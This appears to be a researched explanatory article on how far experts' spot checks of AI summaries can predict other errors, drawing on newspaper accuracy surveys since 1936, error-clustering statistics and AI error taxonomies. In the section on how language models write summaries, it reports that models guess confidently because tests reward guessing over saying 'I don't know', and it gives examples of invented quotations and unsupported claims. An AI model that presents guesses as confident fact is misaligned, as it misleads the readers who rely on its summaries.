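# What errors caught by experts show about the reliability of AI summaries

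## What is an expert trying to learn from a spot check?

An AI summary is a shorter version of a source text, written by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The source text may be a report, a recording or a set of web pages. Most people who read a summary never open the source text, because they want to save time. A reader who knows the subject can still judge part of the summary from memory. This is a spot check, meaning a check of only some of the claims, where a claim is one statement that can be judged right or wrong by itself. Researchers have tested newspapers in a similar way since 1936, by sending published stories to the people named in them and asking them to point out mistakes.

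Suppose a flood engineer reads an AI summary of an inquiry report on a river embankment that gave way. The summary contains 20 claims. She worked on the site and can judge five of them without opening the report. Three are right. One gives the date of the collapse as 14 March instead of 12 March. Another attributes to the inquiry's chair a remark that there was no warning, but she heard a local farmer say it. She has to decide how far to believe the other 15 claims, which cover rainfall records, insurance and the law on who maintains the bank, subjects she knows little about. Misattributed quotations do reach print. In May 2026, Axios reported in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* that the New York Times had found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality.

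The engineer could use the two errors she caught to judge the unchecked claims in the same summary, the summary's main point, and AI summaries in other fields. Each of these inferences can be wrong for a different reason.

The expert first wants to know how many of the 15 unchecked claims are wrong. Two errors in the five she checked suggest about six in the other 15, but only if the two groups are similar. She did not choose the five at random; they were the ones she happened to be able to check from memory. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes specialists checking AI answers about scholarly papers. They rarely caught false citation details, and then only by chance, as when one of them noticed errors in their own name. The kinds of claim an expert can check may also be the kinds a model handles well. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and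 Diakopoulos, 2025) tested three AI tools on a journalist's task using documents about the proposed US ban of TikTok. The tools mostly got names and numbers right but made errors in interpretation and attribution. Someone who checked only the dates and figures would have been too confident in the tools' answers.

Another risk in judging a summary's main point by its details is that some details matter more than others. Detail accuracy is the share of specific claims (names, numbers, dates, quotations) that are right. Main-point accuracy is whether the summary gives a reader the right idea of what happened or what was found. A two-day error in the date of the collapse doesn't affect the explanation of why the bank failed. An error in who said "no warning" matters more, because attributing a farmer's complaint to the chair makes it sound like a finding that nobody could have foreseen the failure.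 On a checklist, the two errors count the same. A summary can also get every detail right and leave out the main finding.

The causes of error vary with the subject, so mistakes in a summary on engineering may not show how far the engineer should trust the summary of a tax ruling she read yesterday. She may still be wary of repeating the mistake that the novelist Michael Crichton complained about, in which newspaper readers see the nonsense in stories on their own subject and then trust the rest of the paper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect errors to vary by subject. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there exactly once, then a model that has completed only its first stage of training should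 get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Subjects full of rarely mentioned facts should therefore produce more errors than well-covered ones. The result applies to models that answer from memory, and rarity should matter less when the model has the right document to work from.

### How a language model writes a summary

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to learn which sequences of words are probable. It then produces new text piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before. Further training makes it follow instructions and reduces some kinds of error. Kalai and colleagues show that the first stage of training would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. They argue that these errors persist through later training because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing scores better on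 average. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Those wrong dates looked just like correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) note in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models often state errors in an authoritative tone. The engineer therefore cannot rely on the wording to show which claims to doubt.

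Yona and colleagues also distinguish models that rely only on what they learned in training from models that can consult outside sources. A model of the first type can write a passable summary of a famous report without being given the text, drawing every detail from training. More often, the model is given documents. A user may paste in the whole source text, or a system may search a collection and pass on the parts that look relevant, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built such a system and traced its errors to the steps that caused them. Their system splits the documents into passages, retrieves those closest in meaning to the request, reranks them with another model, and passes the top few to the language model that writes the answer.

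The source text may already contain errors. If the inquiry report has a wrong figure, a faithful summary will repeat it.

Retrieval can miss the passage that matters. Leung and colleagues asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred to "the country" and never named the Philippines, so the search missed it, and the response attributed the typhoons to geography, climate and topography in general. In another test, the question was which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The system found the passage giving one defendant eight years but ranked it too low to pass on, and the answer named the other defendant, who had received four. A spot check of the claims in a response can easily miss this kind of loss, because the missing passage adds no claim to check.

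A model can introduce errors when it condenses, even when it has the right source text. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) describes two kinds. A summary sentence may leave out needed context, which changes the meaning, or it may merge separate pieces of information. Leung and colleagues saw the second kind when their system compared two companies' debts. One company had cut its liabilities by $30 million, but the system reported $50 million because the model had wrongly added two numbers together.

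Finally, the error may be in the wording. Hagar and colleagues found that an AI summary turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a statement of fact about the dangers of TikTok, without mentioning the senator. The model may also add material that no document contains. When asked for a hospital patient's past medical history, the system that Leung and colleagues built listed Parkinson's disease and its symptoms, although the record described a man in general good health before his present illness.

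The engineer sees only the wrong date, which could have come from any of these places. If the report's own dates are unreliable, other dates in the summary are suspect too. If the model miscopied one number, the error is much weaker evidence about the others. She can find out which happened by checking that page of the report.

### Faithful claims and true claims

A claim is faithful if the source text supports it, whether or not the source text is true. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws the same line between faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or instructions, and factuality errors, which conflict with what people can verify about the world. An invented example shows how the two come apart. Suppose the inquiry report contains this passage:

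> The embankment failed in the early hours of 12 March. The county had inspected it in 2019 and found no defect. "We had no warning," said Ruth Palmer, who farms the land below.

And suppose the AI summary condenses it to this:

> The clay embankment failed on 14 March. A county inspection in 2019 had found no defect. The chair of the inquiry said there was no warning.

The county did its inspection in 2017, but whoever typed the report got the year wrong. The embankment is indeed clay, although the report doesn't mention it.

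| Claim in the summary | Does the source text support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The inspection found no defect | Yes | Yes |
| The inspection took place in 2019 | Yes | No |
| The embankment is clay | No | Yes |
| The embankment failed on 14 March | No | No |
| The chair said there was no warning | No | No |

The summary gives the year as 2019, which matches the report but is wrong. It also mentions clay, which is correct but not supported by the report. An engineer who knows the site and works from memory will mark the year, the date of the collapse and the quotation as errors. A colleague who has never seen the site but has the report open will also mark three errors, but with the clay in place of the year.

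Researchers differ on how to classify true information that a summary adds to its source. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence passes only if the source document supports every factual claim in it, so a sentence that adds information fails even if the information is true. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) labels a sentence "fabricated" only if neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it, so a true addition does not get that label.

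Claims that are faithful to their source but false turn up in ordinary use. *Is the LLM response wrong* (Willison, 2025) gives an example from Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking online information. Google's AI mode usually handled a well-known piece of misinformation about a photograph correctly but occasionally repeated it as true, and the wrong answers accurately summarized web pages that were wrong. Caulfield objects to calling such answers hallucinations, a word that first meant invented material and that people now apply to any error.

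### Wrong claims and wrong summaries

The claim error rate is the share of checked claims that are wrong. The summary error rate is the share of summaries with at least one error. People call either one "the error rate", but the two can be very different.

If each claim in a 20-claim summary has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. So about 46% of such summaries contain an error, although only 3% of the claims are wrong. For a claim error rate *e* and *n* independent claims, the summary error rate is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With the same 3% claim error rate, 14% of five-claim summaries and 78% of 50-claim summaries contain an error.

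Longer responses can therefore hide an improvement in the accuracy of individual claims. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that individual claims from GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those from the model before it, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because the new model made more claims per response. In the arithmetic above, if the claim error rate falls from 3% to 2.3% while summaries grow from 20 claims to 25, the summary error rate falls only from 46% to 44%.

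The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in AI text they are not. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) does the same calculation for ten items that are each right 90% of the time and gets a 35% chance of a flawless output, but warns that one early misreading can spoil everything that depends on it. The specialists in *An Expert Schema* saw this happen when the system was asked about "BVI noise", the sound of helicopter-type blades cutting through swirling air. The system expanded "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem" and went on to discuss the wrong kind of sound source.

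Clustering changes the summary error rate even when the claim error rate stays the same. If 100 summaries contain 20 claims each and 3% of the claims are wrong, there are 60 errors. If each error is in a different summary, 60% of the summaries contain an error. If the errors are all the claims in three summaries, 3% do. The 46% figure assumes that errors are independent, and the more they cluster, the further the true rate falls below it.

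OpenAI's reported share of responses with errors is well below what we would expect if errors were independent. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, an OpenAI chart covering models from 2025, gives the model o3 a claim error rate of 12.7% and an average of 7.7 correct claims per response. If errors were independent, about 70% of responses of that length would contain at least one. OpenAI reports 22%, but that figure counts only responses with a *major* error. Clustering of errors and the mix of long and short responses may also explain some of the gap. Definitions also differ between reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a response as wrong if it contains any error, and tests the model on conversations in which users had already flagged mistakes, where errors are far more common than in ordinary use.

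Because errors cluster, the engineer's two errors suggest that this summary contains more errors than the model's average record would predict. In the TikTok study, 28 of 40 responses contained no error, and the faulty responses from Gemini averaged four errors each. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in small open models writing without documents, an unsupported claim made the next claim between 1.08 and 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported, and the figure rose with the size of the model. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier work in which error rates often rose toward the end of a response, so an expert who checks only the opening sentences may be checking the most accurate part.

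## How did researchers measure news errors by asking the people in the stories?

Mitchell Charnley, a journalism professor at the University of Minnesota, published the first survey of this kind in 1936. He wanted evidence to test critics' claim that newspapers are always wrong. He clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies and mailed each one to a person named in it, asking for any mistakes. They returned 591 and reported at least one error in 46% of those. Researchers were still using the method more than 70 years later, and *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019) attributes the method's success partly to its simplicity.

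A study like Charnley's is called a source survey, because journalists call the people who give them information "sources". The person checking the story is in much the same position as the flood engineer with her AI summary. Someone who spoke at a council meeting knows what happened there, but may know nothing about the budget figures in the story's next paragraph.

### How a source survey works

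Scott Maier of the University of Oregon ran the largest survey with Philip Meyer. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) describes the procedure. The researchers first clipped every locally produced, bylined news story from a newspaper's front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400. They left out sports, columns, reviews and editorials. Because they took every eligible story, nobody could pick only the ones that looked doubtful.

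They then chose the first person mentioned in each story who had witnessed or taken part in the event. They looked up addresses on the web and telephoned or emailed when an address was missing or wrong. They didn't mail anything until they had collected all 400 stories, because reporters who heard about the survey might have started to take more care.

Each person received a four-page questionnaire listing possible errors. The list included factual errors, which can be checked against a record, such as a wrong date, and judgement errors, such as an omission or a wrong emphasis. The person also rated how serious each error was. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that when people did not answer, the US researchers followed up with an email, a reminder postcard and three mailings of the questionnaire.

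Finally, the researchers counted the errors. Most surveys report the average number of errors per story and the share of stories with at least one. That share corresponds to the summary error rate, but the surveys have no claim error rate because nobody counted the claims in each story. We therefore can't conclude that a newspaper with errors in 50% of its stories was less accurate than an AI model with errors in 3% of its claims.

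### Seventy years of American results

The journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces the following figures from Maier's 2005 paper. Some of the years are publication dates and others are survey dates.

| Researcher | Year | Stories with an error | Errors per story | Stories returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley | 1936 | 46% | 0.77 | 591 |
| Brown | 1965 | 41% | 0.86 | 143 |
| Berry | 1967 | 54% | 1.52 | 270 |
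| Blankenburg | 1968 | 60% | 1.17 | 332 |
| Marshall | 1974 | 52% | 1.12 | 267 |
| Tillinghast | 1980 | 47% | 0.91 | 270 |
| Maier | 1999 | 55% | 1.13 | 286 |
| Maier and Meyer | 2005 | 61% | 1.36 | 3,287 |

The studies covered different kinds of newspapers. Charles Brown surveyed 42 weeklies in Oklahoma and found the lowest share of stories with errors. Porlezza suggests that weeklies did better because they have more time to process the news. Fred Berry studied three dailies in the San Francisco Bay Area, William Blankenburg compared a rural paper in Oregon with a suburban one in California, and Hal Marshall studied two competing papers in Tucson.

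Researchers disagree about whether newspapers have become less accurate. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era*, write that error rates have been rising, while Stray thinks they have held about steady. Stray's view fits the table better, because Blankenburg had already found errors in 60% of stories in the 1960s, and the surveys covered different newspapers and used different lists of errors.

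The 2005 survey covered 14 metropolitan and regional newspapers, including the *Miami Herald*, the *Detroit Free Press* and the *San Jose Mercury News*. The researchers sent 4,800 stories to people named in them and got 3,287 back (68%). These people found an error of some kind in 61% of the returned stories and a factual error in 48%. The share with a factual error ranged from 42% to 57% across the papers. In a wider sample of 22 newspapers from the same project, the share with any error was 59%, which is why both figures are cited.

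With so many stories, chance alone would move the 61% by less than two percentage points either way. However, the newspapers were not a random sample, because the researchers chose places where earlier surveys had measured how much people trusted their local paper.

### Switzerland, Italy and Denmark

Source surveys have been mostly American, and Poynter (2012) notes that many countries had never had one. Porlezza and colleagues repeated Maier's survey in 2008 with five regional dailies in Switzerland and five in Italy. They took 200 stories from each paper, left out agency reports and questioned no one more than once. They sent one fewer reminder than the American survey had.

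| Country | Stories sent | Stories returned | Response rate | Stories with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,800 | 3,287 | 68% | 48% |
| Switzerland | 1,000 | 504 | 50% | 60% |
| Italy | 1,000 | 154 | 15% | 52% |

The Swiss papers had the highest error rate, although the researchers had expected Italy's to be highest because they thought journalism there was less professionalised. Porlezza and colleagues do not conclude that Swiss newspapers are less accurate than American ones, because they studied only five Swiss papers and think Swiss sources may be less willing to let a small error pass. Swiss sources rated the errors they found as less serious than American sources did, and trusted their newspapers more. Editing may also explain the higher Swiss error rate, since at least two full-time editors traditionally read an American story before publication, while European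 reporters tend to review each other's work.

The latest study in Porlezza's 2019 table of the main accuracy studies is the Swiss survey, but a later one was done in Denmark. For *Credibility and the Media as a Political Institution*, Blach-Ørsten and Burkal (2014) sent questionnaires to 906 people who had appeared in Danish newspapers, news websites and television reports during one week of November 2011. Of these, 596 (66%) answered, and 547 confirmed that a journalist had interviewed them. Only 14.1% reported a factual error.

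The Danish researchers note that many reporters in Denmark send quotations to their sources before publication so that the sources can correct names, titles and figures. The Danish questionnaire may also explain part of the difference. It asked about misspelled names, wrong job titles or ages, other personal details, and "other types of factual errors". The American questionnaire listed misquotations and wrong headlines separately, and these were the two most common factual errors, in 21% and 15% of stories. Danish sources could report a wrong headline only if they remembered it and counted it as an "other" error.

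People report even fewer problems without a checklist. Gallup asked Americans who had been involved in a news event whether reporters had told their story accurately, and 78% said yes. Many of them may have noticed a wrong age or a misspelled street and still thought the story was accurate. An expert who calls an AI summary "basically fine" is making the same kind of overall judgment, and could well find several errors using Maier's checklist.

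A 2009 Irish study gives some idea of what checkers other than the sources would find. Its researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 (54%), close to the usual American result. With so few items, chance could move that figure by 13 points either way. The researchers also asked 134 sources about stories in which they appeared, and 3.4% of them called the errors serious. In summarizing the study, Blach-Ørsten and Burkal copied the 3.4% correctly but wrongly described it as the share of items with a factual error.

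### What the surveys miss

The percentages cover only stories whose questionnaires were returned. If everyone who ignored Maier's questionnaire had found nothing wrong, errors would appear in 42% of the stories he sent, instead of 61%. If they had all found an error, the figure would be 73%. The same calculation for factual errors gives a range of 30% to 80% in Switzerland and 8% to 93% in Italy, so we can learn very little from the Italian survey. Porlezza and colleagues call its results exploratory.

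These are extreme cases, and the truth is probably not close to either. Even the direction of the bias is hard to guess. People with a grievance have more reason to fill in four pages of questions. But Porlezza and colleagues suggest that some Italians may not have answered because they doubted the study would change anything, and those people may have had plenty of errors to report.

Each story also had only one checker. Slate notes that Maier's study relied on the sources to judge what was wrong. Some of the errors they marked may have been disagreements with the reporter, which would make the error rate too high, but they also missed errors outside their knowledge, which would make it too low. Blankenburg also found that people were less critical of stories by reporters they knew.

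Sources are also unlikely to notice errors they introduced themselves. *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (Tillinghast, 1982) cites a finding that sources marked errors in 42% of stories that relied on one source and 52% of stories that relied on several. The single-source stories may have been more accurate because they were probably simpler, but they also contained no other source's account for the checker to dispute. When the American sources in Maier's survey explained why errors had occurred, they blamed wrong information from a source in under 1% of the faulty stories.

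Finally, the method works only for stories that name somebody the researchers can reach. It misses stories written entirely from documents. It would also miss the worst kind of fabrication, in which a reporter invents the only witness in a story, because the researchers would find no address for the witness and the story would drop out of the results.

Porlezza and Russ-Mohl accept that sources' judgements are open to interpretation, but argue that nobody is better placed to find mistakes across many articles. The usual alternative is to compare each story with an official record, but most facts in a news story have no such record, and the records can be wrong too.

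### Why not count corrections?

Newspapers publish corrections, which are much easier to count than the answers to thousands of questionnaires. Maier tested how many errors they cover by searching ten of the newspapers for corrections to the 1,220 stories in which sources had found factual errors. The papers had corrected 23 of these stories, or just under 2%. No paper had corrected more than 4.2% of its faulty stories.

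One reason is that most people do not complain. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier writes that only about one source in ten had told the newspaper about an error. Many thought it too small to matter. Others thought a correction would do no good, or feared that the paper would take revenge. Sources said they had reported factual errors in 130 stories, but the newspapers corrected only four of those stories, or 3%. Yet most American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows when a newspaper detects an error.

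Maier's data suggest that newspapers were more likely to correct front-page stories, stories with many errors and stories with especially bad ones, although 23 corrections were too few to be sure. If corrections were a random sample of errors, the low correction rate would matter less, because we could multiply the number of corrections by 50 to get a fair estimate of the number of errors.

The number of corrections also depends on how hard a news organization looks for errors. The *New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, when it was publishing a telephone number and an email address for complaints. Slate argues that the increase came from better collection of errors rather than worse reporting. National Public Radio, a US broadcaster, adopted a stricter corrections policy in 2008 and soon had nearly as many corrections in one month as in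 the previous two years. More careless reporting surely can't explain an increase that large. A count of the mistakes users report to an AI company would have the same weakness.

### Errors come in clusters

The table of American surveys can be used to test whether errors fall independently, as the simple calculation for AI summaries assumed. If each story contains many claims, each with the same small, independent chance of being wrong, and the average story has *m* errors, then the share of stories with at least one error should be about 1 − exp(−*m*), where exp is the exponential function. This is the earlier formula for the summary error rate, rewritten so that it doesn't require the number of claims.

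If errors occurred independently, Maier's average of 1.36 per story would put at least one error in about 74% of stories, but he found errors in 61%. William Tillinghast's average of 0.91 would give 60%, and he found 47%. The other six surveys in the table show the same pattern, with gaps of between 8 and 24 percentage points. Errors were concentrated in fewer stories than independence would predict. Stories with errors in the 2005 survey had an average of 2.2, compared with the 1.8 expected under independence.

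The source's checklist could create some of this clustering. A person unhappy with one quotation can tick both "misquoted", a factual error, and "quotes distorted", a judgement error. But factual errors also cluster when counted alone. In the ten newspapers that Maier used to study corrections, sources returned about 2,480 stories and found 2,615 factual errors. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 65% of the stories would have at least one, but only 49% did.

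Factual errors and judgement errors also tend to occur in the same stories. In the 2005 survey, 48% of stories had a factual error, 46.5% had a judgement error and 61% had at least one of the two, so about 34% had both. About 70% of the stories with a factual error also had a judgement error, compared with about 25% of the stories without one. Double ticking must explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it. This is encouraging for spot checks, because it suggests that checking the easy details gives some indication of how reliable the harder-to-judge parts are.

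Errors cluster partly because some stories are longer than others. In *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast (1982) mailed 496 stories from two San Jose papers that shared a newsroom to their sources and got 270 back. Sources found errors in 40% of the stories under 10 inches long and 63% of those over 20 inches. A longer text, including an AI summary, can contain more errors even if each claim is just as reliable.

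Length can't be the whole explanation, though. If errors were independent among stories of the same length, those percentages would correspond to an average of about 0.5 errors in a short story and 1.0 in a long one. For 47% of all stories to contain errors, most would have to be short, and the overall average would be about 0.65 errors per story, but Tillinghast found 0.91.

Some stories are probably worse reported than others. Sources in both the United States and Switzerland most often said that errors occurred because the reporter did not understand the subject, and one misunderstanding can cause errors in several sentences. Certain subjects also seem harder to report. In San Jose, sources found errors in 63% of general news stories and 58% of those on government, but in 40% of police and court stories and 32% of stories on specialist subjects, mostly education and transport. However,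 Tillinghast found no effect of a reporter's experience and no clear direct effect of deadlines.

The rest may come from the checkers. A strict checker who marks every imprecise word could report five errors in a story where an easygoing one reports none. The surveys can't separate strict checkers from bad stories because each story had only one checker. The Swiss and Italian researchers also made sure that no checker saw more than one story. To separate the two, researchers would have to send each story to several people, or several stories to each person.

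Errors can also spread from one story to another. Charnley's sources said that many of the mistakes they marked had already appeared in earlier articles. Marshall found the same errors in both Tucson papers. If two stories, or two AI summaries, took a fact from the same place, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A rough calculation shows how much the errors found in part of a story should change a reader's estimate for the rest. Suppose that error rates vary between stories in a way that matches Maier's results (using a gamma distribution, a standard choice for rates that vary), and that a reader checks a random quarter of a story. Before the check, the reader should expect 1.0 errors in the other three quarters. That estimate should fall only slightly, to 0.8, if the reader finds no errors, but rise to 1.4 after one error and 2.0 after two. If errors were independent, the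 estimate would stay at 1.0 whatever the reader found.

These figures assume that all the variation comes from the stories. If much of it comes from some checkers being stricter than others, two errors are weaker evidence about the story. The flood engineer can get some idea of how strict she is from her other reading about embankments. If she marks two claims in five as wrong in nearly everything she reads on the subject, including reports by colleagues she trusts, her two errors are weak evidence about this summary. If she usually finds no errors, the two she found are a good reason to doubt the other 15 claims.

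## Which kinds of error should be counted?

The flood engineer marked a wrong date and a remark attributed to the wrong person. She might have marked more with a list of errors to look for. The newspaper researchers gave their checkers such a list, and by the 1980s it had grown to 14 categories. Tillinghast lists them as omissions, underemphasis, overemphasis, misquotations, faulty headlines, spellings, names, ages, other numbers, titles, addresses, other locations, times and dates.

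Fred Berry first divided errors in news stories into factual errors and judgement errors in 1967. He counted omissions, faulty headlines, overemphasis and underemphasis as judgement errors, and the rest, including misquotations, as factual errors. Whether a story overemphasizes something depends on what the checker thinks mattered. In one 1960s case, a reporter mentioned a new school official's race near the top of the story. The story's source called this an error because it made race seem more important than the official's qualifications.

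William Blankenburg objected that headlines and misquotations don't fit easily into either group. A headline can be right word by word and still leave a wrong impression. One man in the San Jose survey agreed that he was a Klansman and was running for office, but objected to a headline that called him a Klan candidate. Without a recording, an argument over a misquotation is often about what the speaker meant, even though misquotation seems to be a matter of fact. Tillinghast examined the complaints of misquotation in San Jose, decided that most were about judgement, and moved misquotation into that group.

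The choice of which errors to count as factual affects which kind seems more common. Tillinghast classed 63% of the errors that sources marked in San Jose as judgement errors. If he had counted misquotations as factual errors, as Berry did, the figure would have been 53%. If he had also counted headline errors as factual, as the large American survey of 2005 did, it would have been 47%, and factual errors would have been the majority.

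When an AI summarizes a document, misquotations are factual errors, and they are easier to classify because the checker can look up the exact words.

The list of factual errors may also be too short. Steve Barkin and Mark Levy studied newspaper correction columns in 1983 and found that wrong descriptions and wrong explanations made up more than 32% of the factual errors. None of the 14 categories covers either kind. For example, a story could have every name, date and number right but say that the river flowed over the embankment when it had seeped through.

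### Which errors are common in newspapers?

Porlezza and colleagues give the share of stories in which sources marked each kind of error in the American and Swiss surveys. The questionnaires split two of the older categories, so a source could mark a quotation as wrong or distorted, and a number as wrong or misleading.

| Error marked by the source | US stories | Swiss stories |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual errors** | | |
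| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Wrong location | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Wrong time | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Wrong date | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Wrong address | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Wrong age | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| **Judgement errors** | | |
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 34.5% |
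| Distorted quotation | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Sensationalized story | 18.3% | 21.0% |
| Misleading number | 12.7% | 14.3% |
| Understated story | 10.6% | 4.7% |

In both countries, the most common complaint was that the story left out something essential. Complaints about quotations were nearly as common, while wrong ages and addresses were rare.

The percentages are shares of all stories, and many stories don't give anyone's age, so the low figure for ages doesn't show that newspapers are especially careful about them. But nearly every story has exactly one headline, so the 14.7% is close to a claim error rate for American headlines, as judged by the people in the stories.

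A study of health news in Taiwan shows that an error rate can depend heavily on which stories are counted. For *新聞媒體如何建構科學真實* ("How the news media construct scientific reality"), Chang (2013) had two coders compare 224 newspaper stories with the research papers they described. About 11% of the stories that mentioned the research subjects, such as people, animals or cells, got them wrong. But only half the stories mentioned the subjects, so the same errors appear in 5% of all stories.

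### How a longer list changes the result

In 1974, James Tankard and Michael Ryan published a survey of scientists whose research had appeared in 20 newspapers. Their checklist had 42 categories of error, and 8.8% of the scientists found no error in the story about their work. Two years later, Lynn Pulford used a shorter checklist for 166 stories from nine Texas dailies, and 29.4% of the scientists found no error.

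The longer list probably explains part of the difference, since each extra category is another chance to mark something, but it can't easily explain all of it. Chang gives results for two complaints that appear in both surveys. Scientists said the story left out relevant information about methods in 35% of cases in the earlier survey and 22% in the later one, and that it presented speculation as fact in 20% and 12%. The Texas scientists reported fewer problems even in the same categories, so either the stories they judged were better or they were less critical.

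Chang's own results are easier to compare, because they come from one set of stories and the same two coders. The coders checked what each story said about when, where, how and on whom the scientists collected their data. About 14% of the stories got at least one of these four facts wrong, but 93% left at least one out. A critic could describe the same 224 stories as mostly accurate or almost all faulty, depending on whether they counted omissions.

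Some omissions are hardly worth counting. In the same study, 69% of the stories did not give the year the research paper came out, which few newspaper readers would care about. Other omissions matter a great deal, such as leaving out that an experiment was done on rats.

Researchers have never agreed on which kinds of error to count. Carsten and Illman (2002), in *Perceptions of accuracy in science writing*, found no consensus on how to classify scientists' complaints about articles on their work. Many of these complaints concern completeness or style. The 2005 American survey has two sets of error rates because Philip Meyer and Scott Maier sorted the same answers into factual and judgement errors differently. An error rate, including one for AI summaries, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kinds of error it counts.

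### The lists made for AI summaries

Computer scientists usually test whether a summary is faithful, so their lists describe ways of departing from the source text.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divided unsupported content into two kinds that researchers still use. An intrinsic error misrepresents material in the source text, often by contradicting it, while an extrinsic error adds material that isn't in it. One BBC article in their study reported that the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith would run for mayor of London, probably against Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he had held it. Another system called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is an extrinsic error.

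A third system gave the year of the election as 2016. The article didn't mention the year, so this was also extrinsic, but it was true. More than 90% of the extrinsic material in the study was false. The systems of 2020 were far weaker than today's, so that percentage is less applicable now than the distinction is.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, made a finer list of seven categories. They illustrate it with a text reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019:

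- A predicate error gets the action or relation wrong, for example by saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine.
- An entity error gets the person or thing wrong, such as a COVID-19 vaccine instead of the Ebola one.
- A circumstance error gets the time, place, manner or degree of certainty wrong, for example by dating the approval to 2014.
- A coreference error is a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or thing, or to nothing at all.
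- A discourse link error connects statements wrongly, as when the summary puts the vaccine trials before the work that led to them.
- An out-of-article error is an addition, like the extrinsic errors above.
- A grammatical error makes a sentence too garbled to understand.

Three people judged each sentence, and 91% of their judgements agreed with the majority on whether it contained an error. When all three thought a sentence was wrong, only 74% of judgements agreed with the majority on the kind of error. A count of errors by type is therefore less reliable than a total count.

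Recent work still builds on both lists. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) uses the FRANK categories to test whether language models can find errors in summaries. *InFi-Check* (2026) combines the lists, treating predicate, entity, circumstance and discourse errors as types of intrinsic error. The labels are still not fully consistent. One example in *InFi-Check* changes a claim that box-office takings "should still reach" $9 billion into a claim that they already have. *InFi-Check* calls this a predicate error, while Pagnoni and colleagues place the degree of certainty under circumstance.

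Other recent labels describe mistakes that are easy to overlook. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) records a case of "unsupported specificity": a research paper said that families of language models write in similar styles, but the AI summary named GPT and Claude as the most similar pair. *Averaging Bias* gives an example that a checker looking only for the number six would miss. A football summary put Barcelona six points clear, although the article said that the manager was six games from winning the title.

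FRANK has no category for omission, because its annotators judged each summary one sentence at a time. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which covers summaries of conversations, counts omissions as "incompleteness", separately from hallucinations such as attributing a remark to the wrong speaker.

The longest list comes from journalists. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had newsrooms in 18 countries evaluate AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) sorts the problems into 38 types in seven groups. The groups cover accuracy, direct quotations, context, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing by the assistant, sourcing, and operational problems such as refusing to answer a legitimate question. Sourcing has 14 types because the assistants give links,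 and a link can go wrong in many ways. The types overlap, and one answer can have several.

### Matching the news list to the AI lists

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) argues that research on factual errors now concentrates on language models and neglects the mistakes people make. It builds a list of human errors from published corrections and treats those corrections as representative. There is reason to doubt this, because Maier found that newspapers corrected under 2% of their faulty stories. The following table compares the 14 news categories with the AI lists described above.

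| News category | Closest category for AI text |
|---|---|
| Wrong name, age or title | Entity error |
| Wrong number | Entity or circumstance error |
| Wrong time, date, address or location | Circumstance error |
| Misquotation | Invented quotation, altered quotation or wrong speaker |
| Omission | Missing detail or viewpoint (not in FRANK) |
| Overemphasis | Editorializing or overconfident tone |
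| Underemphasis | Missing viewpoint, in part |
| Faulty headline | No counterpart |
| Misspelling | No counterpart, unless it changes a name |
| No counterpart | Wrong action or relation |
| No counterpart | Wrong order or cause |
| No counterpart | Pronoun with the wrong referent |
| No counterpart | Addition to the source text |
| No counterpart | Invented link, or a link that doesn't support the claim |
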